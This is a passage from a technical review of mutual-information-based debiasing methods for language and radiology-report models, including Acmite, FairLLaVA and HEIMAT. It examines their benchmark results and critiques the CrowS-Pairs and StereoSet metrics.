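| Phi-4-mini | 59.06 → 55.63 | 67.45 → 64.39 | −1.59 → −0.46 | 73.10 → 73.24 |
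| Qwen3-4B | 57.50 → 56.25 | 67.54 → 67.02 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 68.21 → 68.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.44 → 59.38 | 70.68 → 68.06 | 1.55 → 0.71 | 75.54 → 74.29 |

Every bias score improved, but some of the changes are very small. The CrowS-Pairs percentages are consistent with a test of 320 sentence pairs, so the preference changed in a net 11 pairs for Phi-4-mini, 13 for Llama and only four for Qwen3.

Training Phi-4-mini without the L_MI penalty gave a CrowS-Pairs score of 55.00, slightly better than the full method's 55.63. The improvement on this benchmark therefore doesn't depend on the penalty, though a difference of two pairs is too small to show that the penalty does harm. The penalty seems to help on StereoSet, where the score was 67.05 without it and 64.39 with it, and on BBQ, where the score was −1.52 without it and −0.46 with it.

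Switching the adapter on selectively protects general ability. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on common-sense questions was 69.21% with the adapter always on, and 76.93% with selection, which switched it on for 9.25% of the questions. But selection may also distort the CrowS-Pairs score. If the program switches the adapter on or off separately for each sentence in a pair, it may compare a probability from the adapted model with one from the original. The stereotypical sentence is more likely to trigger the adapter, so if the adapter makes ordinary sentences less probable, the score would fall without any change in the model's associations. This might explain why the score was unexpectedly worse, at 58.13, when a lower threshold switched the adapter on for 97% of the inputs.

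Lan and colleagues also give four examples of longer text. In one, the original model continued a story about a new chief executive and an assistant by making the executive a man and the assistant a woman. After training, the continuation mentioned neither gender. This is the kind of change the method should produce, but the researchers chose the examples and don't report how often it happens.

### Equal quality for different patients

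Removing information from a model's internal states can also discourage the model from using an attribute as a shortcut. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) train a model to write reports on chest X-rays. Such reports rarely mention race or gender, but X-rays contain traces of both, and the model may rely on these traces instead of looking for signs of disease. They therefore penalise information about a patient's race, age and gender in a summary of the model's middle-layer states. To estimate this information, they use CLUB with a small classifier, which they train at the same time as the model.

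In a test with age, Wang and colleagues instead trained the classifier first and then froze it. The generated reports matched the reference reports less closely, with a word-overlap score of 10.48 compared with 13.96. This supports their decision to keep updating the classifier during training.

Bhosale and colleagues measure success by whether reports are equally good for each group. They compared their model with LLaVA-Rad, a similar model without the penalty. On a score that checks the findings and their locations, the gap between the best and worst age groups fell from 19.97 to 5.60 points, and the gap between races fell from 6.20 to 3.50. The overall score fell slightly, from 29.80 to 28.52. On another score, which counts clinically significant errors, the gap between races grew from 8.02 to 9.97. The race results are uncertain because some groups were small, with only 51 Hispanic and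 77 Asian patients in one analysis.

These results give little evidence about whether the text depends on the group. The researchers don't report how much a new classifier could still learn about the group from the states after training. Even if the summary contained no information about race, the reports could depend on race through details the summary leaves out.

Diseases aren't equally common in all groups, so independence would also be the wrong goal here. In the test data, 82.3% of the reference reports on women and 74.5% of those on men mentioned fluid around the lungs, compared with 83.9% and 80.4% of the model's reports. The model's text depended less on gender than the radiologists' reports did because it mentioned fluid too often in reports on men. There are no matching figures for a model trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not be the cause.

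### Better scores or less dependence?

| Source | What should become independent | How the penalty is calculated | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mentioned gender and internal states | Classifier, on weighted human sentences | Numbers of texts about men and women |
| Li and colleagues | Protected columns and advantages | The model's own probabilities | Mutual information and gaps in predictions |
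| *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* | Group word in the prompt and next token | Exactly, for one token | Benchmark scores |
| Lan and colleagues | Stereotype in the prompt and response | Along a fixed response | Benchmark scores |
| Bhosale and colleagues | Patient's group and internal states | Classifier | Gaps in report quality |

Li and colleagues have the strongest evidence of reduced dependence because they report mutual information before and after training. Wang and colleagues' counts also show a reduction for gender and type of job. The evidence for HEIMAT and Acmite is mostly better benchmark scores, which can improve without a matching fall in mutual information.

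CrowS-Pairs counts only which sentence in each pair is more probable, not by how much. A model gets the ideal score of 50 if the stereotypical sentence is much more probable in half of the pairs and much less probable in the other half, even though its text depends heavily on the group. Training can also push the score below 50. After HEIMAT's training on gender and race, BERT's score for religion fell from 71.39 to 43.81, so the anti-stereotypical sentence was now more probable in most pairs.

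CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet both measure bias with token probabilities. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) found that debiasing changed scores of this kind more than scores based on inferences between sentences, so the two benchmarks may make a debiasing method look more effective than a different kind of test would.

Better scores could also come from the extra training itself. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) says that researchers usually compare a debiased model only with the original, and recommends adding a model trained on the same data without any debiasing. Li and colleagues make a comparison of this kind, because they start from a GPT-2 already trained on the original table. HEIMAT partly substitutes for one by reporting two sizes of training run. With 5,000 prompts and a quarter of the inserted words, BERT's overall CrowS-Pairs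 score was 61.21, no better than the original 60.48, but with 20,000 prompts and all the words it was 51.86. A little training of this kind isn't enough to improve the score, but the larger run also involved more training, which could account for some of its improvement. Lan and colleagues removed L_MI and L_dir one at a time but never both, so their results don't show how much of Acmite's improvement came from training on the cleaned responses alone.
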